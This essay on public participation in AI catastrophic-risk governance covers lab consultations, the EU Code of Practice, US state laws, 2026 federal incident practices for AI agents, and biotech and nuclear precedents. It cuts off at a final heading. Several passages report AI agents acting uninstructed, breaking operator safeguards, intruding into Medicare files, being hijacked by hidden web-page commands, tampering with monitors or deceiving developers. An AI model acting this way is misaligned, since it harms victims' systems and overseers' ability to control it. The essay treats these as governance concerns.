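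Practitioners saw public participation as a way to make AI benefit society and to serve their employer's mission, but the labs used it only occasionally. They had no common standards for it and did not agree on what to call it. Groves found several obstacles: the work took a lot of time and money, management and other teams had different incentives, practitioners were often cut off from the people building the products, and commercial secrecy limited what they could do.

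A dozen interviews are too few to show how common each problem was, and the companies have done more since. But events at the time fitted the practitioners' accounts. Groves notes that Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022 and that Microsoft laid off its entire ethics and society team in March 2023. Teams like these would probably have run the consultations.

Groves also found that participation is harder when a system has no clear use. She contrasts general-purpose models with Sepsis Watch, a tool that nurses and doctors helped to design for their own hospital to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developers knew who would use it and for what. A company that trains a general-purpose model has no equivalent group of users to consult, and much of the design work that the public might influence happens later, at other firms that build on the model.

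Such work may have little effect even when the discussion goes well. For example, in 2018 Google DeepMind and Britain's Royal Society of Arts held a citizens' jury of fewer than thirty people on when it is appropriate to let software make decisions. Groves could find no clear plan for how the jury's conclusions would affect DeepMind's research.

### The questions nobody put to the public

None of these exercises appears to have covered what level of capability makes a model too dangerous to release, whether to deploy a dangerous model with safeguards, or how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. A company may have asked these questions elsewhere, such as in unpublished research or a 2026 exercise.

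The public may also have had some chance to comment on AI risks in general. Groves reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project announced "alignment assemblies" in May 2023 to gather people's hopes and fears about AI, and one of these seems to have asked Americans which risks mattered most to them. A company could use such a ranking to decide whether to worry more about pandemics than about job losses, but not to decide how small the chance of a pandemic must be before it may release a model.

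In the Anthropic exercise, the researchers labelled three of their 21 starting statements as related to existential risk, including one that the AI should not act in a way that might threaten humanity. A version of that statement passed the vote, so the public constitution includes a rule that the model should prefer the response less likely to threaten or eradicate humanity. Few people would vote against that rule, but Anthropic could train a model on it and still not know how thoroughly to test the safeguards against someone who wants help making a pathogen, or whether to delay the release until that testing is done.

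This is partly because the researchers designed the exercises for a different purpose. Huang and colleagues turned statements into training instructions, which cannot settle whether a company should release the model. They note that they did not address public input into governance decisions, and they worried that their work might distract from such input or be mistaken for a suitable way to gather it.

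OpenAI covers severe risk and model behaviour in separate documents, and its public surveys have been about the behaviour document, the Model Spec. Separate documents make sense for the staff who maintain them, but that does not explain why the public should advise on only one.

Even within the Spec, the public has the least influence over rules on catastrophic risks. OpenAI ranks the Spec's rules by authority, and in 2025 it said that the higher a rule ranked, the less likely the company was to adopt a public proposal to change it. Users and developers cannot override the highest-ranked rules, which include those against behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks. Participants could therefore more easily influence how a chatbot discusses an election than how it responds to a question about nerve agents.

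OpenAI is cautious because participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. It wants more deliberation and expert input before it makes more consequential changes. Its survey would have been a poor way to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. But this is a weakness of the survey rather than of public input in general, since Meta's forums had already given ordinary people time, opposing arguments and experts to question.

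Money and secrecy probably matter too, though the companies do not appear to have given them as reasons. A company can change how its chatbot talks about politics at little cost, but a public verdict that a finished model is too dangerous could cost it months of revenue. To seek that verdict, the company would also have to show participants some of its test results, and the practitioners Groves interviewed felt constrained by commercial secrecy even on a much less sensitive subject.

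In 2023 OpenAI argued that letting people influence the rules of systems like ChatGPT was one way to avoid an undue concentration of power. That argument applies more strongly to the decisions on which OpenAI has not consulted the public, such as whether to release a model that could help cause a catastrophe. That decision concentrates far more power in the company than deciding what its chatbot may write for a political campaign.

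## What laws and official guidance give to outsiders

A company that consults the public voluntarily can choose the subject and stop at any time. Legislators can remove that discretion, but in Europe and the United States they have mostly required AI companies to publish their safety policies, submit to expert checks and report serious incidents to the authorities. These laws give people without expertise, who would bear much of the harm, little beyond a place to send a complaint.

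### Expert evaluators under the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

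The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary and says it adds no obligations to those in the Act. But a company that signs the Code promises to carry out its measures, and the Commission then enforces the Act mainly by monitoring whether the company keeps that promise. Since 2 August 2026, companies that breach the Act have faced fines. The Code is therefore less optional than the AI RMF, which no one enforces.

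A signatory must have independent external evaluators test a new model before putting it on the European market. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company and have expertise in the risk concerned. The company must give them enough time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has committed itself as firmly to external testing.

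A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that has been through the process. The second is when the company searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception could matter a good deal, because qualified evaluators are scarce and several companies may want them at the same time.

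After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models that pose new risks. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The evaluators cannot stop a release. The signatory tells the AI Office, which oversees these models within the Commission, whether and how their findings informed its decision. The signatory also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the requirement to set these criteria in advance offers some protection, because a company then cannot relax them just before a release. However, a signatory can update its framework if it explains the change in a changelog, so a company that expected a difficult decision could still relax its criteria beforehand.

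### Where lay people come in

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice mentions people without technical expertise in several places. When a signatory gathers background information about a risk, it can use "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods", for example to learn how models affect vulnerable groups. The company can choose from a list of eight kinds of methods, which includes web searches and literature reviews and puts these participatory methods last.

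Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, is similar. Signatories must monitor their models and, in doing so, "take into account" eleven example methods, including collecting user feedback, providing anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, and holding "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders". They must consider the examples but do not have to adopt all of them. A company could pay for bug reports and scan social media for signs of misuse without ever speaking to an affected stakeholder such as a water utility, provided that this was appropriate monitoring of the risk.

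Some freedom of this kind makes sense, since a company would learn little from talking to affected groups about whether thieves had copied its model's weights. It would learn more about manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks. Teachers or election officials might notice a change in how people argue and what they believe long before it appeared in the company's logs. Samwald and colleagues could have required some contact with affected people for manipulation and left it optional for the other risks.

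The rules on explaining decisions give outsiders a little more. A signatory must state in its framework whether input from external actors influences the decision to develop or release a model and, if so, how. In its report on each model, it must say whether such input informed the decision. As with the Seoul commitments, a company can comply by answering no. It sends the full answer to the AI Office and publishes a summary, with sensitive material removed, only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

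Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office after learning that their model was involved. They have two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. If an agent opened private files on a European health portal, and this counted as a serious breach, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office. OpenAI took at least twice that long to tell the Australian government about the Medicare files. But the Code sets no matching deadline for telling the portal's operator. The developer must name the victim or affected group in its report if it can, but the victim would depend on an official or the company to pass the news on.

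### Drafting the Code

The Code came out of a much more open process than any it prescribes for companies. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024. According to the Commission, they held three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and governments, and drew on over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) gives a lower count of around 1,000 stakeholders in the working groups and provider workshops, who had sent in 354 written comments on the first draft.

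The drafting of the Code was more open to organised interests than to the general public. The European Commission said that participants in the first plenary had to be eligible stakeholders who had signed up by 25 August 2024. The drafts appeared that winter, after the deadline had passed.

Participants also had unequal access to the drafters. Companies that provide general-purpose models had their own workshops, where they could speak directly with the chairs in every drafting round. The European Commission justified this by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to these companies. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, found that fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

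Everyone else took part in large online meetings. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had to submit questions beforehand through a polling tool and that the organisers normally took only the ten most popular. They said they could not unmute themselves or write comments, but could react to a speaker with an emoji. The Commission had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but the group's sources said it had not. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

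The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of workshops reserved for providers. The Commission could more easily have defended the workshops openly, because a rule on testing models will work badly if its drafters have not talked to the people who run the tests, and because the Code is voluntary and needed companies to sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Act had not obliged the Commission to include civil society at all. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers.

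Access to the drafters probably mattered more than the number of participants. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the compulsory risks to the optional ones, and the third draft made that change. In the final Code, non-discrimination appears only among the examples that companies draw on when they look for further risks. This does not prove that lobbying caused the change, because the drafters also had a legal reason for it. The AI Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and much weaker software can discriminate too. Another reason for caution is that Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous insiders. Still, civil society groups objected to the weaker treatment of fundamental rights, and they had far less time with the drafters.

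The campaigners also objected to the consultants whom the Commission hired to support the drafting. One consultancy, Wavestone, won a partner award from Microsoft while doing this work. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. This work carried some influence, since few drafters would read 1,600 submissions in full. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that ties like Wavestone's are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they might be politically problematic.

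Whatever its faults, the process let a writers' association or a rights group read three drafts and object in writing before the text was final. Signatories do not have to give outsiders a similar chance when they write or change their own frameworks.

### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the most disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that includes a way for anyone to contact the company. The water utility's security manager could therefore contact the company, though it would not have to reply.

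The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. The law does not name the AI RMF, but it is an obvious candidate. A developer could cite it and ignore its provisions on outside feedback. However, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a developer that breaks its own published framework. If a company's framework voluntarily promised to answer every report from an affected organisation within a week, that promise would become enforceable. A cautious legal department may therefore advise the company to promise less.

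Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services through the same mechanism as developers, so a victim can turn to the state when a company does not answer. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, but if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow, though. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither the utility's failed logins nor the Medicare intrusion is known to have injured anyone, so each would qualify only if the agent had deceived its developer in this way. A member of the public who reports an incident must give reasons why it qualifies, but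 an outsider could seldom know about such deception because the evidence is usually in the company's logs.

Employees can see those logs, but the law protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. This provision would not protect an engineer on the product team who noticed the logins, or a safety researcher who warned the utility directly. The EU chapter's drafters worried about similar gaps in Europe and recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel.

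New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and report to the state. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. A public body with permanent staff may be more useful to outsiders than a reporting channel alone, if it investigates what people send in.

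Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it does not require audits. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits help people outside the company will depend on whether the auditors assess the danger itself or only check whether the company followed its own policy.

### The October 2026 incident practices

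Federal guidance now addresses the case of an escaped agent and an unsuspecting victim, which none of these laws was mainly written for. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate AI agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order told federal agencies to use the term, according to ExecutiveGov.

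The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or safeguards. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green explain in the National Law Review that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. The Hugging Face attack is the sort of event the agencies describe.

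Under these practices, a company should have channels for receiving outside reports and independent external auditors in place before any incident, and its leaders should start a training run only when they are satisfied with the assessed risk. After an incident, the company should notify every party whose system the agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems were used only to reach another target. It should also share timelines and transcripts with the victim's incident responders.

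This provision is the most useful one for victims in any of the instruments, and it is much more specific than NIST's earlier advice to tell affected communities about incidents. With a transcript, the operators of a health portal could see which files the agent opened and which weakness it used. But the company does not have to send one, because the practices are voluntary. Existing laws do require companies to report some cyber incidents to government. The agencies remind companies of these laws and invite them to share further details, including near misses, with NIST and the NSA.

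Some people would fall outside even this guidance. The utility suffered only failed logins, so its systems were arguably neither compromised nor exploited. The agencies also treat an agent as instructed if a criminal hijacked it with commands hidden in a web page, so such a hijacking would not by itself count as a control incident, even though a clinic whose records the agent then copied would need the same information as any other victim. The practices can also help companies that deploy agents for customers, but the agencies wrote them mainly for training and evaluation.

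Victims could still benefit indirectly. The lawyers expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. If courts agreed, a hospital harmed because a developer kept quiet could cite the practices in a lawsuit, once it found out what had happened.

Few potential victims seem to have had a say in the text. ExecutiveGov reports that feedback came from Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium, which works on monitoring and containing agents. According to MeriTalk, NIST planned the group for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, so hospitals and small software platforms would not be obvious members. An earlier NIST workshop, held in May, drew a broader group of more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia, standards bodies and civil society, but it took place before the Hugging Face attack and covered AI incidents of all kinds.

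NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the practices for public comment, as it had done twice with the AI RMF. Speed is a plausible reason, since the agencies issued the document three months after the attack and a public consultation could have taken longer. The developers' knowledge was indispensable for the technical parts, such as how to keep an agent from tampering with its own monitors. It was less relevant to what a victim needs to hear and how soon, which a hospital's security team could have answered quickly. NIST plans a community of interest on incident management, with workshops and exercises, that could give such people a part in later versions.

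### The instruments against the five degrees

Reporting channels are hard to place on the scale from disclosure to shared decision because the outsider has to make the first contact. The table lists them as consultation because a company or agency receives the information but does not have to act on it.

| Degree | State laws | Voluntary codes and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53 and RAISE Act: published frameworks | EU Code: public summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk. AI RMF: notice of incidents to affected communities. October practices: notice to owners of compromised systems |
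| External review | SB 315: annual independent audits from 2028. SB 53: description of how the company uses third parties | EU Code: independent evaluators before release, with two exceptions. October practices: external auditors |
| Consultation | SB 53: contact point at the company and a state channel for incident reports | AI RMF: feedback from outside the development team. EU Code: community consultation and dialogue with affected groups, as examples only. October practices: inbound reporting channels |
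| Deliberation | None | None |
| Shared decision | None | None |

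## How the public was brought into decisions on recombinant DNA and nuclear power

None of the AI laws or guidance so far provides for deliberation or a shared decision, but public authorities have brought lay people into decisions about severe technical hazards before. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether Harvard and MIT could safely carry out recombinant DNA research. In the 1980s a public inquiry into a British nuclear power station led the safety regulator to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable and invite comments on them.

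### A board of residents in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, for example by inserting a foreign gene into a bacterium. In 1974 a panel of prominent scientists warned that some of the new molecules might be dangerous. One worry was that a bacterium engineered to resist antibiotics could escape. The next year researchers met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. Some people had wanted laboratory technicians, custodians and other members of the public to take part, but the participants were mostly senior scientists, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, released safety guidelines on 23 June 1976.

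On the same day, Cambridge's city council held a packed hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for this research. According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations. Councillor David Clem objected that NIH was funding and encouraging the research while claiming to regulate it.

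The council voted five to four the following month for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, the two strictest of four levels of laboratory protection. The council later extended it by three months. The council also told the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

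In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained how he chose the members. Some people had suggested a panel of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists. He rejected this too, because the issue had arisen from a dispute among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side. He also saw a problem with scientists controlling experiments in which they had an interest.

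Sullivan instead named nine residents, including a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner chaired the group. None of them did research in the field, but they were not a cross-section of the city. Several worked in health, and Sullivan told The Harvard Crimson that he had picked people "who have participated in Cambridge life".

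The board had to consider whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. It could request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' own safety committees, take questions from residents and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that board members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. Cambridge Day, which counts seven members instead of nine, reports that they met twice a week for four months and ran the board like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides.

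The members agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council adopted almost all their recommendations by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use organisms weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Universities had to train all laboratory staff, test the organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any had survived in a worker's gut. The city banned experiments that needed stronger containment. It could fine a violator $200 a day and close the laboratory.

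The residents on the board only advised the council, which could have ignored them, but the universities had to follow the council's decisions. For Harvard, this was close to a shared decision, because people outside the university set conditions before the work began and could stop it.

### How well the board did

Scientists on both sides of the dispute respected the board's work. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1977 that the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, said the board's members had educated themselves successfully and shown sober judgement, and that Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. The council had split five to four over the moratorium but was unanimous about the ordinance. The process therefore produced a decision that the losing side could accept, which has some value even for people who think the original fears were exaggerated.

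It is harder to say whether the added safeguards prevented any harm. GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), a report by the US Congress's audit office, called the safety record of recombinant DNA research exemplary. It added that many scientists thought the technique posed little risk compared with work on hazardous chemicals or infectious diseases. If they were right, Cambridge's laboratories would probably have had a good record under NIH's guidelines alone.

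According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had "the more polished argument", although the existing data also supported them. This is one reason for caution about the verdict, because lay jurors can mistake fluency for evidence, and universities usually have more practised speakers than their critics.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate dealt almost entirely with accidental release and ignored bioterrorism. Sullivan's instructions to the board also focused on accidental release, with tasks on containment, monitoring and accidents such as fires. They limited the board to public health within Cambridge, although an escaped organism could have crossed the river to Boston. The board's tasks did not include weighing the medical benefits of the research.

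In November 1980 the Cambridge city council reactivated the board to examine commercial manufacturing with recombinant DNA (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The ordinance had also created a permanent city committee to review research proposals and inspect laboratories. That committee continues under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022). Few other American cities followed Cambridge's example.

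### Community members on biosafety committees

A weaker form of public involvement spread across the United States through NIH's rules. Nearly every research university must have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews recombinant DNA experiments before they begin. The University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership* quotes the NIH rule, which requires at least five members. At least two of them must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. This applies even if the institution pays an outside firm to run the committee, according to NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs*.

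Cambridge's ordinance required only one community member, but the city's Health Policy Board had to approve that person. Under NIH's rule, the institution appoints both outside members. This may help explain the results of GAO's 1987 survey of the committees' chairs, which drew 261 replies. Most outside members came from genetic engineering. The chairs considered this the least important background for an outside member and public health the most important, yet only about a quarter of the committees had an outside member from public health.

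About 70 per cent of the chairs said these members raised the community's concerns, and 76 per cent would have kept them even if NIH had not required it. But 54 per cent did not think outside members were a valuable way of telling the community about the research. Only a small minority shared the common objection that outside members threatened commercial secrets, and three-quarters rejected another, that the committee spent too much time explaining technical matters to them. However, the chairs were assessing their own committees, and outside members who were geneticists would have needed little explanation. The survey is therefore better evidence for including independent experts than for including lay members.

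Undark's investigation suggests that the public had gained little more from the system by 2022. Institutions must give the minutes of committee meetings to anyone who asks. In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond requested minutes from 390 committees and found that many universities would not share them and some committees seemed inactive. When Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for recent minutes, none had sent any after six weeks. Four eventually sent minutes and invited the reporter to a meeting. NIH told Undark that it does not audit the committees because that is not its role as a funder.

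Undark also found that community members were often scientists or biosafety experts. They can still be useful. At Columbia University, one with clinical research experience asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS had adequate procedures to keep the two viruses apart, which a neighbour with no scientific training would probably not have thought to ask. But Zach Adelman, a former chair of Virginia Tech's committee, doubted that any institution had achieved the public participation NIH intended.

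Lay members can contribute more if someone prepares them. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Guidance for IBC Community Representatives* (2023) suggests asking who will do the experiment, who trains and supervises those people, why staff are leaving, and whether any accident has sent someone to hospital. Someone who has managed a restaurant kitchen could judge many of the answers without scientific training. The department also advises committees to send out technical documents early enough for someone to explain them to members.

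Boston has given its own authorities more power. Research in the two highest categories of laboratory needs approval from a committee convened by the city's health commission, and the city council has 30 days to raise concerns about the riskiest projects. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the council had never used this power. She said the local rules could delay research and did not necessarily make anyone safer. The university has an interest in fewer rules, but it voluntarily publishes all its committee's minutes. Most of the institutions Undark approached in New York were slow to provide theirs.

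NIH is modernizing its biosafety policy, and ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, submitted comments in March. NIH could make the community seats more useful, without adding any, by requiring a local health board to approve the people who fill them, as Cambridge did in 1977.

### The Sizewell inquiry and the published limits

Cambridge residents decided whether particular research could proceed, but they did not say how much risk would be too much. Britain's nuclear regulator tried to set such a limit in numbers.

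In a British public inquiry, an inspector hears a project's promoters and objectors and then reports to the government. Sir Frank Layfield conducted the inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station proposed for the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report, he wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", but that the public had too little information to understand how the regulator reached its decisions. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on tolerable risk as a basis for public, expert and parliamentary opinion.

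The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which HSE revised in 1992. HSE held that the people who bear a risk should have a part in the final judgement and are entitled to good technical advice. It acknowledged that many experts disagreed, thinking that ordinary people could not grasp figures about risk or preferred to believe there was none.

HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it more or less as it is. The 1992 edition gives these yearly risks of death for the two categories.

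| Yearly risk of death | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for a member of the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable, so the operator need not pay for further improvements |

Between the limit and the broadly acceptable level, an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Just below the limit, it must keep spending on safety until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement, so a plant that exposed its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 11,000 would not satisfy HSE merely by being under the limit.

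HSE derived the figures mainly from risks that people already ran. Few workers outside jobs such as deep-sea fishing and diving faced a risk above 1 in 1,000, so HSE made that the limit for workers and divided it by ten for the public. The public limit was about the same as the average risk of dying in a road accident. This comparison is imperfect because, as HSE itself observed, people want involuntary risks to be much lower than those they choose. Someone who accepts the danger of driving to work has not agreed to an equal danger from a nearby reactor. The duty to reduce risks further partly meets this objection.

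The public had a chance to dispute the figures, but few people used it. The authorities asked for comments by 6 May 1988, and 24 organisations and individuals had responded by late July, according to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary proceedings. The Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE, published the comments.

A second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, had a more visible effect. Michael Barnes, who conducted it, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE kept the limit of 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as its benchmark for new nuclear stations. Unlike written consultation, an inquiry gave critics of the figures an inspector who had to reach a conclusion about a particular plant.

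HSE left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks, and did not claim that its figures settled whether Britain should build reactors. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* explains that the designers of a later reactor used HSE's broadly acceptable level of risk as a target.

### Why accidents that kill many need a separate limit

A limit on each person's risk can permit an enormous disaster. Suppose that an event has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and would kill a tenth of the population, with everyone equally exposed. Each person's yearly risk of dying in it is the probability of the event multiplied by the chance that it kills that person (author's own calculation):

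1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

This just meets HSE's limit for a member of the public. But in a country of 57 million people, roughly Britain's population at the time, the event would kill 5.7 million.

Many small, unconnected accidents could give each person the same risk as the single event. They would kill about 5,700 people in a typical year, but hospitals could treat the injured and the government could learn from each accident. With the single event, nobody would die in most years, and then millions would die at once.

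HSE therefore treated what it called societal risk separately. A major accident can destroy a power supply, make land unusable and disrupt political life. HSE also noted that people take a single event with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because it raises questions about who was responsible. Ideally, HSE would have valued each of these harms, multiplied each value by the harm's probability and added up the results, but it could not because there was no agreed way to value them.

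The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) compared nuclear accidents with other large hazards. After safety improvements at the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, the estimated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. The Thames Barrier's designers had to keep the chance of an exceptional tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 was perhaps the highest yearly chance of a major event that society would tolerate, and that society should aim for less than 1 in 5,000. Society could reasonably demand a lower chance where it had a choice about the hazard, as it did with nuclear power.

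The imagined event that kills a tenth of the population would also just meet this ceiling. HSE had much smaller disasters in mind, and for nuclear power it used an accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people. Anyone who applies the ceiling to a greater catastrophe must lower the permitted probability as the number of deaths rises. HSE's document does not settle how steeply the probability should fall, which depends on values as well as engineering.

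### Where the precedents fit AI

Sullivan's reasons for choosing residents apply fairly well to AI. Researchers disagree about how dangerous the most capable models are, and many of the people who know these models best work for the companies that sell them. HSE's division of labour could also apply. Specialists would estimate the risk, and the public and its representatives would weigh it against the benefits, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each do both themselves.

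Cambridge residents could walk to the hearing, and their city council had authority over the laboratory they were worried about. By contrast, an AI company can release a model to users in dozens of countries on the same day, so no city council, and probably no national parliament, represents everyone at risk. Britain already had a small version of this problem in 1992, when HSE noted that an accident at a French reactor could affect southern England, but HSE could not include the French reactors in its estimates.

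HSE's main limit also applies to one plant at a time. If five AI companies each exposed everyone to a separate risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total would be about five times the limit. HSE recognised this problem with reactors, since an accident could happen at any station in a national programme.

Both precedents also depended on an authority that could refuse permission. A British nuclear operator needed a licence before it began construction, and its safety case had to satisfy the government's inspectors. At power stations, the operator periodically shut down each reactor for inspection and could not restart it without the inspectors' consent. OpenAI now writes safety cases as well, but no licensing authority has to approve them before a release. A citizens' panel that decided a model was too dangerous could not stop the company without some equivalent of Cambridge's power to close a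 laboratory.

Both processes were much slower than the release of an AI model can be. Cambridge paused its research for about six months, and six years passed between Layfield's report and HSE's revised figures. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after naming it the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. A panel that started work on the day of such an announcement would have barely begun when the public started using the model. One way round this may be to follow HSE, which published general limits that inspectors could apply to one design after another. A public body could likewise take a year to decide what level of risk is tolerable, as long as a regulator could then apply that decision quickly to each new model.

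The regulator would also have to measure the risk, which may be the hardest part to transfer to AI. Nuclear engineers estimate it from the failure rates of components. In HSE's simplified example, the main pumps that supply a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 attempts, so both fail together about once in 10 million years. AI developers have no comparable records for a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

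HSE was already wary of such figures for software. It thought the best anyone could justify claiming for a safety-critical program was one failure in 10,000 demands, because nobody can test every combination of inputs. It therefore insisted on a simpler, hardwired backup for reactor protection. It also admitted that its calculations could not rule out deliberate interference. Church made a similar complaint about Cambridge. Leaving out deliberate interference matters more for AI, because a person who wants to misuse a model can keep trying until the safeguards fail. The public could reasonably demand a risk below 1 in a million a year, but no company could currently show that its model met that standard.

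## Should the public help decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable?

No regulator appears to have published a numerical limit for AI like the ones HSE set for nuclear power. Companies therefore decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, although their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, doubts that they should do so alone. The Forum wants public discussion and "appropriate governance structures" to settle the question, but it does not say who should run the discussion or whether a company should hold back a model until the discussion ends.

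*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems at each stage of risk management and names the people best placed to work on them. It names developers, standards bodies, researchers and "Affected Stakeholders from the public" for the problem of defining criteria for acceptable risk that relate to actual harm. It does not name the public for later problems, such as applying the criteria consistently or justifying a release. This suggests a division of work in which the public helps set the criteria and specialists judge whether a model meets them.

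### Reasons to involve the public

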